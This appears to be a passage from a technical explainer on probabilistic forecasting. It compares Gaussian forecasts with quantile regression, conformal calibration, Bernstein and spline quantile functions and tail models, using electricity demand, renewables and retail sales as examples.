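The sample size that the free quantile needs to beat the Gaussian is largest near the 0.98 level, where the Gaussian quantile is almost right. At the median the Gaussian has no bias, yet the free quantile is better in any reasonably large sample. For these errors the variance of the sample median is only 62% of the variance of the mean, because huge errors barely move the median.

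These figures ignore the Gaussian's sampling error, so they make the Gaussian look better than it is. With 9 degrees of freedom, as in the temperature errors that Gebetsberger and colleagues studied, the rough calculation puts the break-even at about 840 observations for level 0.9 and 1,100 for level 0.99. Including the sampling error of the Gaussian's mean and standard deviation lowers the break-even points to about 230 and 900. With 3 degrees of freedom, the usual formula for the sampling error of the standard deviation doesn't apply, because a single outlier can dominate the estimate. A sample of 25 observations is also too small to trust a large-sample formula for the free quantile. The sample sizes are accurate only to an order of magnitude.

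### What predictors do to these numbers

Adding predictors raises the break-even points roughly in proportion to the number of coefficients. In a linear quantile regression with k coefficients and a constant spread, the variance of the forecast quantile, averaged over the training data, is k times the value above, while the bias from assuming the wrong shape stays the same.

The electricity regressions of Chęć and colleagues have 14 coefficients and 1,456 days of training data. If their errors followed the t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, the free quantile would need about 350 days at level 0.9 and 15,000 at level 0.99. They would have plenty of data for the first and a tenth of what they needed for the second. (Their actual errors were close to normal, which would push both numbers up further.)

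Adding even one smooth predictor greatly increases the amount of data needed. Wellek (2025), in *An investigation into the statistical precision attainable with a distribution-free method*, examines how many fetuses are needed to estimate the outer centiles of a growth chart. At every age, the share of the population below the chart's 5% limit must fall between 3% and 7%, with a probability of at least 90%. Without predictors, the counting formula gives about 320 observations. With age as the only predictor and normal errors of constant spread, Wellek's method needs 2,350, and quantile regression needs about 2,900 according to earlier calculations. The earlier calculations assumed a simpler curve, so the comparison, if anything, favours quantile regression.

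Wellek's method fits the mean and the spread as functions of age, divides each error by the fitted spread, and reads the quantiles off the pooled ratios. It doesn't assume a normal distribution, but it assumes that the distribution has the same shape at every age, so it can use every observation to estimate every quantile. For strongly right-skewed measurements, it lost its advantage over quantile regression at the lower limit and needed more observations.

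### Quantiles that cover too little

Besides being noisy, a fitted quantile is biased in a particular direction. A 0.9 quantile fitted with many predictors tends to have less than 90% of new outcomes below it, even if the model has exactly the right form. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, proved this for a linear model with normally distributed predictors. With d predictors, n observations, and a small ratio d/n, the coverage of the fitted quantile at a level τ above 0.5 is approximately

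τ − (τ − ½) d/n

With ten observations per predictor, the fitted 0.9 quantile covers about 86% of new outcomes. By symmetry the 0.1 quantile has about 14% of outcomes below it, so the 80% interval between them covers about 72%. (One caption in the paper prints the correction as 1 − τ/2 instead of τ − ½, but the theorem, the proof and the text all have τ − ½.)

Coverage falls below 90% mainly because errors in the coefficients make the line too high on some days and too low on others, and the effects on coverage don't cancel. Suppose the true 0.9 quantile is 112.8 GWh, and the fitted value is 5 GWh too high on half the days and 5 GWh too low on the other half. Coverage is 96.3% on the high days and 78.3% on the low days, which averages 87.3%. Outcomes are denser just below the quantile than just above it, so lowering the line reduces coverage more than raising it by the same amount increases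 it.

Error in the intercept also affects coverage, by an amount that depends on the noise distribution. For normal noise and τ = 0.9, errors in the other coefficients reduce coverage by about 0.33 d/n, and error in the intercept reduces it by another 0.07 d/n. For other distributions the split is different, and error in the intercept can even increase coverage. But the parts that depend on the noise cancel exactly, so the total reduction is (τ − ½) d/n for any noise distribution.

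Bai and colleagues simulated the model with 100 predictors and found that coverage closely matched their theory. They also fitted 0.9 quantiles to six real datasets, and the linear models covered between 88.6% and 90.1% of test outcomes, as expected with so many rows per predictor. With one predictor for every five rows of a medical spending dataset, linear coverage was about 87%, a shortfall of about 3 points, compared with the 8 points that the formula gives.

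Neural networks did much worse. On a dataset of crime rates with 1,599 training rows and 100 features, a network with hidden layers of 64 units covered 76.5% of test outcomes, and one with 512 units covered 63.1%. In the extreme case, a network passes through every training outcome, so its 0.9 and 0.1 quantiles are the same. Bai and colleagues prove that in an overparametrised linear model with symmetric noise, coverage falls to about 50%, whichever level the forecaster asked for.

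A Gaussian forecast also covers too little, but by a smaller margin. With normal errors, ten observations per predictor, and a standard deviation that divides the squared errors by n, its 0.9 quantile covers 87.6%. Dividing by n − d instead raises this to 88.8%. For least squares with normal errors of constant spread, the textbook prediction interval closes the remaining gap by widening the forecast to allow for uncertainty in the coefficients and using a quantile of Student's t distribution instead of a normal quantile. Linear quantile regression has no equally simple formula, because the right correction depends on the unknown density near the quantile.

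### Quantiles that cross

Separately fitted quantiles can also cross. Suppose the fitted 0.8 quantile of demand is 108 GWh at 20 °C and rises by 0.9 GWh per degree, while the 0.9 quantile is 112 GWh at 20 °C and rises by 0.6 GWh per degree. The lines meet at 33.3 °C. At 36 °C, the 0.8 quantile is 122.4 GWh and the 0.9 quantile is 121.6 GWh, but a distribution's 0.8 quantile cannot exceed its 0.9 quantile.

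Estimated quantiles are more likely to cross when their levels are closer together and the model has more coefficients. *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Efficiency in Conformalized Regression* (2025) proves that the two ends of a prediction interval are very unlikely to cross once there is enough training data, but those ends are much farther apart than neighbouring levels in a fine grid. With normal errors, the 0.90 and 0.91 quantiles of demand are 0.59 GWh apart. With 14 coefficients and 1,456 days, the large-sample formula gives the estimated gap a standard error of about 0.57 GWh on an average day, so these two quantiles would cross on roughly one day in seven.

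A simple fix for crossing is to sort the fitted values. On the 36 °C day, the forecaster then reports 121.6 as the 0.8 quantile and 122.4 as the 0.9 quantile. *Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing* (2007) calls this rearrangement and interprets it through random draws. If you repeatedly draw a level at random between 0 and 1 and look up the fitted value at that level, the values you collect have a valid distribution even if the fitted curve goes up and down, and the quantiles of that distribution are the sorted fitted values.

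Sorting the predicted quantiles can't increase their total pinball loss. The pinball loss of a quantile q at level τ is τ(y − q), plus an extra q − y if the outcome y is below q. The extra part doesn't depend on τ, so its total stays the same when two values swap levels. Only the sum of −τq changes, and it is smallest when the values are in the same order as the levels. In the example, sorting lowers the loss by (0.9 − 0.8) × (122.4 − 121.6) = 0.08, whatever demand turns out to be. *Improving Estimates of Monotone Functions by Rearrangement* (2007) makes a similar point about the distance between the fitted curve and the true one.

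Software for grid operators routinely sorts quantiles that cross. *Probabilistic Forecasting*, the documentation of the open-source energy forecasting package OpenSTEF, describes a step that sorts the quantiles in every row. Sorting makes a forecast coherent but not necessarily accurate. If two quantile lines cross by 10 GWh at temperatures far outside the training data, at least one is badly wrong, and probably both are. Large crossings are worth logging before sorting removes them. The next section covers models whose quantiles can't cross.

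### Beyond the last quantile

Suppose a forecaster wants the 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 quantiles and has the observations 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. Minimizing pinball loss without predictors gives 10 for all three, because with n observations the fitted quantile at every level above 1 − 1/n is the largest observation. With five observations, the estimates are therefore the same at every level above 0.8. On average, a sixth of new outcomes would exceed the largest of the five. The Gaussian fit gives 8.1, 11.4 and 13.8, but these values differ only because of the assumed normal shape, since the data contain no information about those levels.

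With predictors, the data become too sparse much sooner. In a sample of 1,456 days, about 15 lie above the 0.99 quantile, so a regression with 14 coefficients has roughly one such day per coefficient. The under-coverage formula gives a shortfall of 0.47 percentage points at this level, which raises the share of misses from 1% to almost 1.5%. That figure is doubtful, since Bai and colleagues found the formula accurate at high levels only when d/n was small.

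Ruas and colleagues penalise abrupt changes in a coefficient from one quantile level to the next, reasoning that a coefficient that jumps between the 0.90 and 0.91 quantiles is probably fitting noise. This improved forecasts for a Brazilian wind farm. The penalty can stabilise the 0.95 quantile using information from the 0.9 quantile, but there are no levels beyond the outermost one to draw on.

Most forecasters stop at quantile levels less extreme than their data could support. One of OpenSTEF's example configurations goes from 0.05 to 0.95, which leaves 10% of the probability outside that range. OpenSTEF's documentation suggests interpolating between the quantiles and extrapolating beyond them if necessary. Extrapolating requires assuming a shape, which quantile regression was supposed to avoid, though only for the tails.

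### Does pinball loss encourage overconfidence?

Some researchers think the loss function itself is the problem. Pinball loss rewards calibration and sharpness in a single number, without requiring calibration to come first. In *Beyond Pinball Loss*, Chung, Char and colleagues (2020) argue that flexible models can end up heavily favouring sharpness. They prove that for any quantile model that is perfectly calibrated on a finite dataset, another model has lower pinball loss at every level on the same data but worse calibration.

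In an extreme case, a model that has memorised the data can report each day's actual outcome as its quantile at every level. Its loss is then zero, but every outcome is at or below its 0.1 quantile, when only 10% should be.

The proposition is about one fixed dataset, and the model in the example had access to the outcomes. On new data, the true quantiles have the lowest expected pinball loss, and they are calibrated. The proposition therefore shows that a low training loss is no evidence of calibration, not that pinball loss has the wrong target. A low training loss under the Gaussian likelihood is no evidence of calibration either.

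Chung and colleagues make a stronger point with a synthetic example, in which the test loss kept falling while calibration on test data got worse. The model with the best validation loss predicted a distribution narrower than the true noise. This can happen because proper scores penalize moderate overconfidence only lightly. If demand errors are normal with a standard deviation of 10 GWh, a forecast with a standard deviation of 8 GWh has an expected CRPS only 1.1% worse than the correct forecast, but its 80% intervals cover 69.5% of outcomes. So a model that cuts its actual errors by 2% but is overconfident by this much still beats a calibrated model on CRPS.

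I think the model with the better score is preferable. Its forecasts contain more information about tomorrow's demand, and its only fault is the width of its intervals, which can be corrected using a few hundred held-out days. Correcting the other model's width would not make its forecasts more informative. Publishing the 80% intervals without checking them would be a mistake.

Chung and colleagues propose a loss that scores calibration and sharpness separately, with a weight chosen by the user. Lettner, El Ashhab and Schäfer (2026), in *Investigating Calibration Challenges in Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting*, repeat the criticism of pinball loss and then test the alternative on European day-ahead prices. Pinball loss won easily:

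| Loss | CRPS | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Pinball | 16.87 | 0.107 |
| Chung and colleagues' loss | 21.74 | 0.273 |

The calibration error is the average gap between the stated level and the share of outcomes below the quantile, so the loss designed for calibration was off by 27 percentage points on average. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because Lettner and colleagues used pinball loss to fit a separate linear regression for each quantile and hour ahead, but used the other loss to train a small neural network, with a weight of 0.5 that they didn't tune. They also suggest that prices drift too much over time for the alternative loss to work well. Pinball loss also did poorly, with an error of 11 points, and their PIT histograms showed bias or overconfidence. The evidence supports checking and correcting the forecasts after training more than it supports replacing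 the loss.

### Repairing intervals with held-out data

The best-known repair comes from Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*. It takes a prediction interval from any quantile model and widens or narrows it until it has the right coverage on data that the model hasn't seen. For an 80% interval:

1. Split the data into a training set and a calibration set of m observations.
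2. Fit the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles on the training set only.
3. For each calibration day, calculate a score: the larger of (lower quantile − outcome) and (outcome − upper quantile). It is positive if the outcome fell outside the interval, and it then measures the distance to the nearest end. For an outcome inside the interval it is negative or zero.
4. Sort the scores and take the one with rank 0.8 × (m + 1), rounded up.
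5. Subtract this number from the lower quantile and add it to the upper quantile in every future forecast.

Suppose nine calibration days have scores of −11, −9, −8, −6, −4, −1, 1, 3 and 7 GWh. Only six of the nine outcomes fell inside their intervals. The rank is 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the eighth score is 3, so every interval becomes 3 GWh wider on each side. An interval of 87.2 to 112.8 GWh for tomorrow becomes 84.2 to 115.8 GWh. If the original intervals had been too wide, the chosen score would have been negative and the intervals would have shrunk.

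The guarantee follows from an argument about ranks. If tomorrow resembles the nine calibration days, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among the ten scores. It falls at or below the eighth calibration score in eight cases out of ten, so the new interval covers tomorrow's outcome with 80% probability. In general, with m calibration days, the coverage is at least the promised share and, if no two scores are equal, at most 1/(m + 1) above it. This holds for any sample size, any distribution of outcomes, and any quantile model, though a bad model gets very wide intervals.

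Romano and colleagues simulated data in which the noise varied between inputs. The older conformal method, which puts a band of constant width around a point forecast, produced 90% intervals with an average length of 2.91. Conformalized quantile regression reduced the average length to 1.99, and both methods covered about 91% of outcomes. The quantile model makes the interval narrow where the noise is small, so the calibration step only has to correct the overall coverage.

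The 80% is an average over possible calibration sets, and the coverage from any particular set can fall below it. The standard deviation of the actual coverage is about 12 percentage points with nine calibration days, 4 with 100 and 1.3 with 1,000. The tails need a lot of data here too, since the rank required for a 99% interval doesn't exist with fewer than 99 calibration days.

Coverage is also an average over all kinds of days. Adding 3 GWh on each side makes a large difference to an interval 8 GWh wide on a mild day, but little difference to one 51 GWh wide in a heatwave. The repaired intervals could still cover 90% of outcomes on mild days and 60% on hot ones. The basic method also doesn't balance misses between the two sides, so all of them could be above the interval. Romano and colleagues give a version that calibrates each end separately, which suits cases where only shortages matter.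 Its guarantee is stronger, but its intervals are usually somewhat wider.

The repair gains little when the original quantiles are already good. Statnett, Norway's grid operator, forecast the flow of balancing power through the cables to Denmark with boosted trees trained on pinball loss. On about 5,600 test points, its 80% intervals covered 80.2% of outcomes before the repair and 81.3% after it, while their average width rose from 151 to 155 megawatts. Statnett thinks the repair could still be useful to protect against future miscoverage.

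### When conditions change

The rank argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration days and tomorrow is equally likely. Time series often violate this assumption. If the standard deviation of the errors was 10 GWh during calibration and rises to 13 GWh because households have installed heat pumps, the 80% intervals will cover 68% of outcomes until someone recalibrates them.

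A forecaster can calibrate on recent data, but a short window again leaves too few observations. Statnett tried a simple version that resampled errors from only the last 20 time steps, and its 80% intervals covered 56% of outcomes. The uncertainty in these flows can change from one quarter of an hour to the next, and the window reacted hours late. Demand errors change more slowly, so a window of several months might be a reasonable compromise for them. The coverage guarantee is then only approximate, so the forecaster should keep measuring coverage.

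### Recalibrating a Gaussian

Held-out data can also correct Gaussian forecasts, and the simplest correction needs very little data. It multiplies all the standard deviations by one constant, as Jordahn and colleagues did with their collapsed networks. This corrects the overall width but keeps the bell shape.

The conformal method can also do without the normal shape. It divides each calibration error by the forecast standard deviation for that day, ignores the sign, and takes the ranked value as before. This value replaces the normal multiplier of 1.28 in the 80% interval. With many t-distributed errors (3 degrees of freedom again), the multiplier would be about 0.95 for the 80% interval and 2.62 for the 98% interval, compared with 1.28 and 2.33 for a normal distribution. Statnett applied this method to a point forecast with a separate model of the spread, and the 80% intervals covered 78%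 of outcomes. The intervals widened and narrowed with conditions but were always symmetric around the forecast, even though the flow was sometimes already at its limit and could deviate in only one direction.

Recalibration corrects the whole distribution by comparing the stated probabilities with the observed frequencies. For example, half of the power cuts with exponentially distributed lengths are shorter than 0.69 hours, which is the fitted Gaussian's 0.38 quantile, so the recalibrated forecast has a median of 0.69 hours instead of 1 hour. Making the same correction at every probability level recovers the skew that the Gaussian couldn't express. *Non-Parametric Calibration of Probabilistic Regression* (Song, Kull and Flach, 2018) lists correcting wrongly assumed Gaussian errors among the main benefits of calibrating a regression model.

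Isotonic regression is a common way to estimate such a correction. It assumes only that a higher input should never give a lower output. Suppose a model forecasts the chance that demand will stay below 110 GWh as 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% on four days, and demand stays below on the first, third and fourth. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the results are 1, 0, 1 and 1. The first two are in the wrong order, so isotonic regression replaces both with their average, and the corrected probabilities are 50%, 50%, 100% and 100%. Four days are too few for a reliable correction, but a thousand give a step-shaped curve that follows the observed frequencies.

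OpenSTEF applies isotonic regression to quantiles instead of probabilities. For each level, it learns a separate map from predicted to corrected values on a validation set. The quantiles are only guaranteed to stay in order if all levels share one map, although the documentation says this method preserves their order. With separate maps, the corrected 0.5 quantile can end up above the corrected 0.9 quantile, so the sorting step should come last.

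Recalibration doesn't add information about which days are harder to predict, so a Gaussian forecast with a constant spread will still be too wide on mild days and too narrow in heatwaves.

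## What lies between a Gaussian and a free set of quantiles?

A Gaussian forecast has two adjustable numbers and a fine quantile grid has 99, with many options in between. It helps to compare them through their quantile functions. The Gaussian's is

Q(τ) = μ + σz

where z is again the standard normal quantile at level τ. Plotted against z, this is a straight line. A forecaster can bend the line, cut it off at a limit, or give it more parameters. Starting from the other end, a forecaster can take 99 separate quantiles and require them to stay in order, or to lie on a smooth curve.

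### Transforming the data first

The smallest change is to fit the Gaussian to transformed outcomes, as with the cube roots of the power cuts. The logarithm is the usual choice for positive, right-skewed outcomes, but it fails for electricity prices, which can fall below zero. The inverse hyperbolic sine

asinh(x) = log(x + √(x² + 1))

works for any number. It hardly changes values near zero, and it behaves like a logarithm for large positive values and like its mirror image for large negative ones.

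Suppose asinh(price/10) is normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.8. The 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 quantiles of the price are then 11.4, 36.3 and 102.7 euros, so the forecast extends much further above the median than below it. There is also a small chance of a negative price. *Aurora-X* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies the same function to every series its forecasting model reads, to compress extreme values, and reverses it at the end.

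The forecast still has only two fitted numbers. With a fixed transformation, maximum likelihood gives the same fit whether we compute it on the transformed scale or in euros. Minimum CRPS does not, because a 50-euro error on an expensive day shrinks on the transformed scale and so has less influence.

A forecaster can also estimate how strongly to transform the data. The Yeo–Johnson transformation controls this with one parameter. At 1 it leaves the data unchanged, and at 0 it takes log(y + 1) of positive values. The likelihood must then include the slope of the transformation at each outcome. Otherwise, maximizing the likelihood would select whichever transformation compresses the data most, because compressed data have a high density.

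### Respecting physical limits

Mayer and colleagues censored their Gaussian solar forecasts, meaning that they moved any probability below zero or above capacity onto the limit itself. With output as a share of capacity, the forecast gives probability Φ(−μ/σ) to exactly 0 and Φ((μ − 1)/σ) to exactly 1. On an early morning with μ = 0.05 and σ = 0.10, for example, the chance of zero output is 31%, every quantile up to the 0.31 level is 0, and the 0.9 quantile is 0.18. They fitted the distribution by minimising its CRPS, which has a closed form.

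Censoring only makes sense if outcomes pile up at the limit. Mayer and colleagues deleted daytime readings of zero, which they took as signs of faults or maintenance, so their censored normal gave probability to an outcome absent from their data. The CRPS penalises this only lightly, because zero is close to low outputs such as 0.5% of capacity.

Truncation suits outcomes that approach a limit without reaching it. It removes the probability beyond the limit and scales up the rest, so the 31% below zero in the example would spread over all positive outputs and the 0.1 quantile would rise from 0 to 0.019. The scaling divides by the probability above the limit, which can be almost zero if a network outputs a very negative μ. In *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts*, Schulz and Lerch (2021) used a logistic distribution truncated at zero and forced μ to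 be positive to keep training stable, so the divisor never fell below one half.

### Adding shape parameters

Student's t distribution adds one parameter to the normal, for the weight of the tails. Johnson's SU adds two, one mainly for skew and one mainly for the tails. Its quantile function is

Q(τ) = ξ + λ sinh((z − γ)/δ)

The price forecast above is a Johnson's SU with ξ = 0, λ = 10, γ = −2.5 and δ = 1.25. The forecaster estimates all four numbers instead of fixing the transformation in advance.

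Generalised additive models for location, scale and shape (GAMLSS) let each of these parameters depend on predictors through its own sum of linear terms and smooth curves. A link function keeps each parameter in its allowed range. For example, Chęć and colleagues modelled the logarithm of the scale as a linear function of past demand, demand forecasts and the day of the week, plus a smooth curve in temperature. A term that adds 0.1 to the logarithm then widens the forecast by about 10%. The usual loss is the negative log-likelihood, with a penalty on curves that bend too much.

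These models can correct heavy tails and skew while using every observation to estimate every quantile. The extra parameters are harder to estimate than the mean and the scale, because days near the centre contain little information about the tails. With four years of daily data, Chęć and colleagues found that letting the shape parameters depend on predictors didn't improve the forecasts, so they kept those parameters constant. A t distribution or a Johnson's SU also has a single peak in most practical fits, so neither helps much with the wind farm before a storm.

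### Counting sales

Shop sales are whole numbers, often zero. The negative binomial distribution is a common choice for them because it can have many zeros and a long upper tail. Its two parameters are r, which is positive, and p, which lies between 0 and 1. Its mean is r(1 − p)/p, and its variance is the mean divided by p.

A shop sells nothing on 70% of days and 10 units on the other 30%. The maximum-likelihood negative binomial fit to its daily sales has r = 0.12 and p = 0.04. It gives zero sales a probability of 67%, which is nearly right, but it gives one sale 8% and ten sales only 0.8%, because its probabilities keep falling after zero.

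Damato, Rubattu and colleagues (2026), in *Intermittent time series forecasting*, also test two distributions that can have a second peak:

- **Hurdle-shifted negative binomial.** With probability π the shop sells something, and the number sold is then one plus a negative binomial draw. With π = 0.3, the zeros are exactly right and the peak can be at ten. The probability of exactly ten sales is still at most 4%, because the variance of a negative binomial can't be smaller than its mean, so the sales spread out over the neighbouring numbers.
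- **Tweedie.** This distribution treats a day's sales as the total of a random number of purchases, each of random size. It has a mean, a dispersion and a power between 1 and 2, and the variance is the dispersion times the mean raised to that power. All three parameters affect both the chance of zero and the spread of positive sales. Positive sales can take any value, which suits goods sold by weight.

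A network or boosted-tree model outputs the two or three parameters and is usually trained on the likelihood. Damato and colleagues got their best estimates of the highest quantiles from the Tweedie. For the shop in the example, a quantile grid is still better than all three.

### Mixing several Gaussians

A mixture of K normal distributions, like the one that He and Zhang fitted to stock returns with K = 4, has the density

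f(y) = w₁N(y; μ₁, σ₁) + … + w_K N(y; μ_K, σ_K)

where the weights are positive and add up to 1. Two components reproduce the wind farm exactly, with weights of 0.5, means of 10% and 90% of capacity, and standard deviations of 3 points. Components with the same mean and different widths give heavy tails, and components with different means and widths give skew. Four components need 11 free numbers, because the last weight follows from the others.

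The loss for a mixture is again the negative log-likelihood, or the CRPS, which also has a closed form. The likelihood's variance problem is worse than with a single Gaussian, because one component can centre on a single training outcome and shrink towards zero width while the others cover the rest of the data. The loss then falls without limit even when the model as a whole fits badly, so practitioners set a minimum width. Training can also leave some components almost unused. A mixture has no formula for its quantiles, so software must search for the value at which F reaches τ.

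### Keeping quantiles in order

The smallest restriction on a free set of quantiles is that a higher level can't have a lower value. *Learning Quantile Functions without Quantile Crossing for Distribution-free Time Series Forecasting* (Park, Maddix and colleagues, 2021) builds this into the network. The network outputs the lowest quantile and the non-negative gaps between neighbouring quantiles, and each later quantile is the one below it plus the gap.

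The softplus function, log(1 + eˣ), which some Gaussian networks use to keep σ positive, can also keep the gaps between quantiles positive. On the 36 °C day, the separately fitted 0.8 and 0.9 quantiles were 122.4 and 121.6 GWh, a gap of −0.8 GWh. Softplus would turn this into a gap of 0.37 GWh. Softplus is never exactly zero, so it can only approximate ties such as the shop's run of zero quantiles. Setting negative values to zero allows exact ties, but a gap stuck at zero then gets no gradient.

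Mayer and colleagues used a variant that adds one layer before the output, which can be fitted to any network and keeps the quantiles in order whatever the earlier layers produce. In a linear program, the extra constraints that prevent quantiles from crossing also work when each quantile depends on its predictors through smooth curves, as in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026).

Pinball loss still works for all of these, and they add little computation in a network. But ordered quantiles can still cover too few new outcomes, and they leave the distribution between and beyond their levels unspecified. When quantiles are built from gaps, an error in a low gap also shifts every quantile above it.

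### A smooth curve: Bernstein polynomials

A stronger restriction is to put all the quantiles on one smooth curve. A Bernstein quantile function of degree d has d + 1 coefficients, α₀ to α_d:

Q(τ) = Σ αₗ × [d! / (l!(d − l)!)] τˡ (1 − τ)^(d−l), summed over l = 0 to d

The weight on αₗ is the probability of getting l heads in d tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability τ. So Q(τ) is the expected value of αₗ when l is the number of heads in those tosses.

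For degree 3 the formula is

Q(τ) = α₀(1 − τ)³ + 3α₁τ(1 − τ)² + 3α₂τ²(1 − τ) + α₃τ³

At τ = 0.5 the four weights are 0.125, 0.375, 0.375 and 0.125, so coefficients of 85, 95, 100 and 135 GWh give a median of 10.6 + 35.6 + 37.5 + 16.9 = 100.6 GWh.

| Level | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile (GWh) | 85 | 87.9 | 92.1 | 100.6 | 113.8 | 125.4 | 134.0 | 135 |

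This is close to the 90, 100 and 125 of the forecaster who worried about a heatwave. To see that the quantiles can't cross, look at the slope:

Q′(τ) = 3[(α₁ − α₀)(1 − τ)² + 2(α₂ − α₁)τ(1 − τ) + (α₃ − α₂)τ²]
= 3[10(1 − τ)² + 10τ(1 − τ) + 35τ²]

When τ is between 0 and 1, none of the three terms is negative and they are never all zero at once, so Q always rises. The same holds for any degree if the coefficients increase. The coin example also shows this, since a higher τ makes more heads more likely and more heads always means a larger coefficient. The density is the reciprocal of the slope, 1/Q′(τ), which at the median is 1/41.25, or 0.024 per GWh.

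Quantiles can cross when the coefficients are not in increasing order. With coefficients 85, 125, 75 and 135, the 0.4 quantile is 102.6, above the median of 102.5. Requiring increasing coefficients prevents crossing but also excludes some valid forecasts, such as the one with coefficients 85, 105, 95 and 135, for which Q rises everywhere.

*Ensemble weather forecast post-processing with a flexible probabilistic neural network approach* (2023) describes a degree-12 network whose coefficients were left unconstrained because a constraint made it less expressive. No quantiles crossed in the tests. The constraint described in the paper requires positive coefficients, which is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent crossing. All four coefficients in the crossing example are positive, and positive coefficients would rule out any forecast below zero. The constraint should instead require the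 gaps between the coefficients to be positive.

Schulz and Lerch predict those gaps with a softplus output and minimise the pinball loss averaged over 99 levels. On their validation data, degree 12 worked better than the degree 8 used in an earlier study. With degree 12, the network has 13 outputs instead of 99, and neighbouring levels share information, which should reduce the noise in each quantile. A higher degree makes the forecast more flexible but increases estimation error.

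The smoothness makes the forecast less accurate when the true distribution has a gap. Suppose a degree-12 function for the wind farm has its first six coefficients at 10% of capacity and its last seven at 90%, which gives the steepest jump it can make in the middle with coefficients in that range. It still assigns a probability of about 32% to outputs between 20% and 80% of capacity, which almost never happen.

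The forecast distribution also has a limited range, which runs from the first coefficient to the last, as *Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles* (2022) notes. In the demand example, the forecast assigns zero probability to demand above 135. If demand does exceed 135, the log score is infinite, while the pinball loss is finite and may look unremarkable.

Forecasters often train several networks and combine them, which is convenient with Bernstein coefficients because averaging the coefficients also averages the quantile functions. Suppose two networks forecast normal demand with standard deviation 10 and means of 95 and 105. Averaging their quantiles gives a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, whereas averaging their probabilities gives a standard deviation of 11.2 because the difference between their means adds to the spread.

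### Straight pieces: splines

A linear spline replaces the polynomial with straight segments that meet at chosen levels, or knots. It can reproduce the worried forecaster's quantiles exactly. With knots at 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the spline starts at 75 GWh and has slopes of 150, 25, 62.5 and 250 GWh per unit of probability. It passes through 90, 100 and 125 GWh at levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and ends at 150 GWh. As long as no slope is negative, the quantiles can't cross. The density within each segment is constant at one over the slope, so the forecast is a histogram in which each bar holds the probability between two neighboring levels.

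Van Belle, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts*, train a network to output the starting value and the slopes, using a CRPS approximated by a sum over levels. In earlier versions, the network also output the knots. Park and colleagues argued that this made the function too flexible to train efficiently. Van Belle and colleagues found the same in preliminary experiments, so they fixed the knots in advance. With a knot near 0.5, a spline can jump between the wind farm's two peaks much more sharply than a polynomial. However, the forecaster has to choose where to put the knots, and the distribution ends at a hard limit unless the forecaster adds tails.

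### Feeding in the level

An implicit quantile network takes the level τ as an input and returns the quantile at that level. *Multivariate Quantile Function Forecaster* (2022) traces the idea to a 2018 method in reinforcement learning, which other researchers applied to time series in 2021.

In the version that Wu and colleagues use, training works as follows:

1. Draw several levels at random between 0 and 1 for each stretch of the series that the model has to forecast.
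2. Turn each level into a list of numbers, cos(πnτ) for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The term with n = 1 falls steadily from 1 to −1 as τ rises, while the term with n = 2 is the same at both ends and lowest at the median. Together they make it easy for the network to treat the centre and the tails differently.
3. Combine this list with the network's internal state and predict the quantile.
4. Compute the pinball loss at the level drawn.

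Averaged over many random levels, the quantile loss is half the CRPS. Once the model is trained this way, the forecaster can request, for example, the 0.93 quantile without retraining, and the number of levels doesn't change the size of the model. Each requested level needs another pass through only the output head.

This procedure does not force the quantiles to stay in order. One remedy is to make the network increasing in τ. *Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting of non-parametric CDFs with Deep Lattice Networks* (2025) does this with deep lattice networks, which can be constrained to increase in chosen inputs. Si, Bishop and Kuleshov (2021), in *Autoregressive Quantile Flows for Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, use networks whose weights are all positive. They point out that the Gaussian is the special case of such a model where the increasing function is a straight line in z.

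The network can output a 0.9999 quantile, but that value isn't necessarily reliable. Only one in 10,000 random levels lies above 0.9999, and few training outcomes exceed that quantile, so the network's estimate there is mostly an extrapolation whose form nobody chose.

### Fixing the values instead of the levels

While a quantile grid estimates the values at fixed probabilities, a binned forecast divides the range of outcomes into fixed bins and uses a network to estimate the probability of each bin, as in classification. The density inside a bin is the bin's probability divided by its width.

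If the outcome falls in bin k, the log score is log(width of bin k) − log(pₖ). The widths are fixed, so training only has to minimise −log(pₖ), the standard classification loss. The bin probabilities don't have to follow any order, so crossing isn't an issue, and two peaks or a spike at zero are easy to represent.

This loss does not depend on the distance between bins, so a forecast that puts its probability in the bin next to the outcome scores no better than one that puts it at the far end of the range. Training on the CRPS, which also has a formula here, avoids this. The choice of bins matters too. An outcome beyond the last bin has zero probability, and Schulz and Lerch found that bins 0.5 metres per second wide gave physically inconsistent wind gust forecasts. They instead started with one bin for each value in the data and merged bins until 20 were left.

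### Adding tails

Quantile grids, Bernstein polynomials, splines and bins do not describe rare events usably, so a forecaster who needs such a description has to assume a shape for the tail. In 1,456 days of data, about 36 outcomes fall above the 0.975 quantile and can be used to fit that shape.

The simplest assumption is an exponential tail, which *TabICLv2* uses beyond its outermost quantiles, with straight lines between the others. Above the highest level α the quantile function is

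Q(τ) = Q(α) + β log((1 − α)/(1 − τ))

so each tenfold drop in the probability of exceeding the quantile adds the same amount, 2.3β. Foster, in *distribution free multi horizon forecasting and vending system*, describes the same combination for product demand at Amazon. It reduced quantile loss by more than 13% below the 3rd percentile and by about 2% above the 97th.

The generalised Pareto distribution is more flexible. It describes the amount by which an outcome exceeds a high threshold:

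F(x) = 1 − (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. A positive ξ gives a heavy tail, ξ = 0 gives an exponential tail, and a negative ξ gives a tail that ends at a finite value. Extreme value theory supports the choice of this family. For most standard distributions, the distribution of the excess over a threshold approaches this form as the threshold rises, whatever the centre looks like. The forecaster therefore makes an assumption only about the tail, and it is much weaker than normality.

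The table continues a demand forecast whose 0.975 quantile is 120 GWh, with σ = 4.

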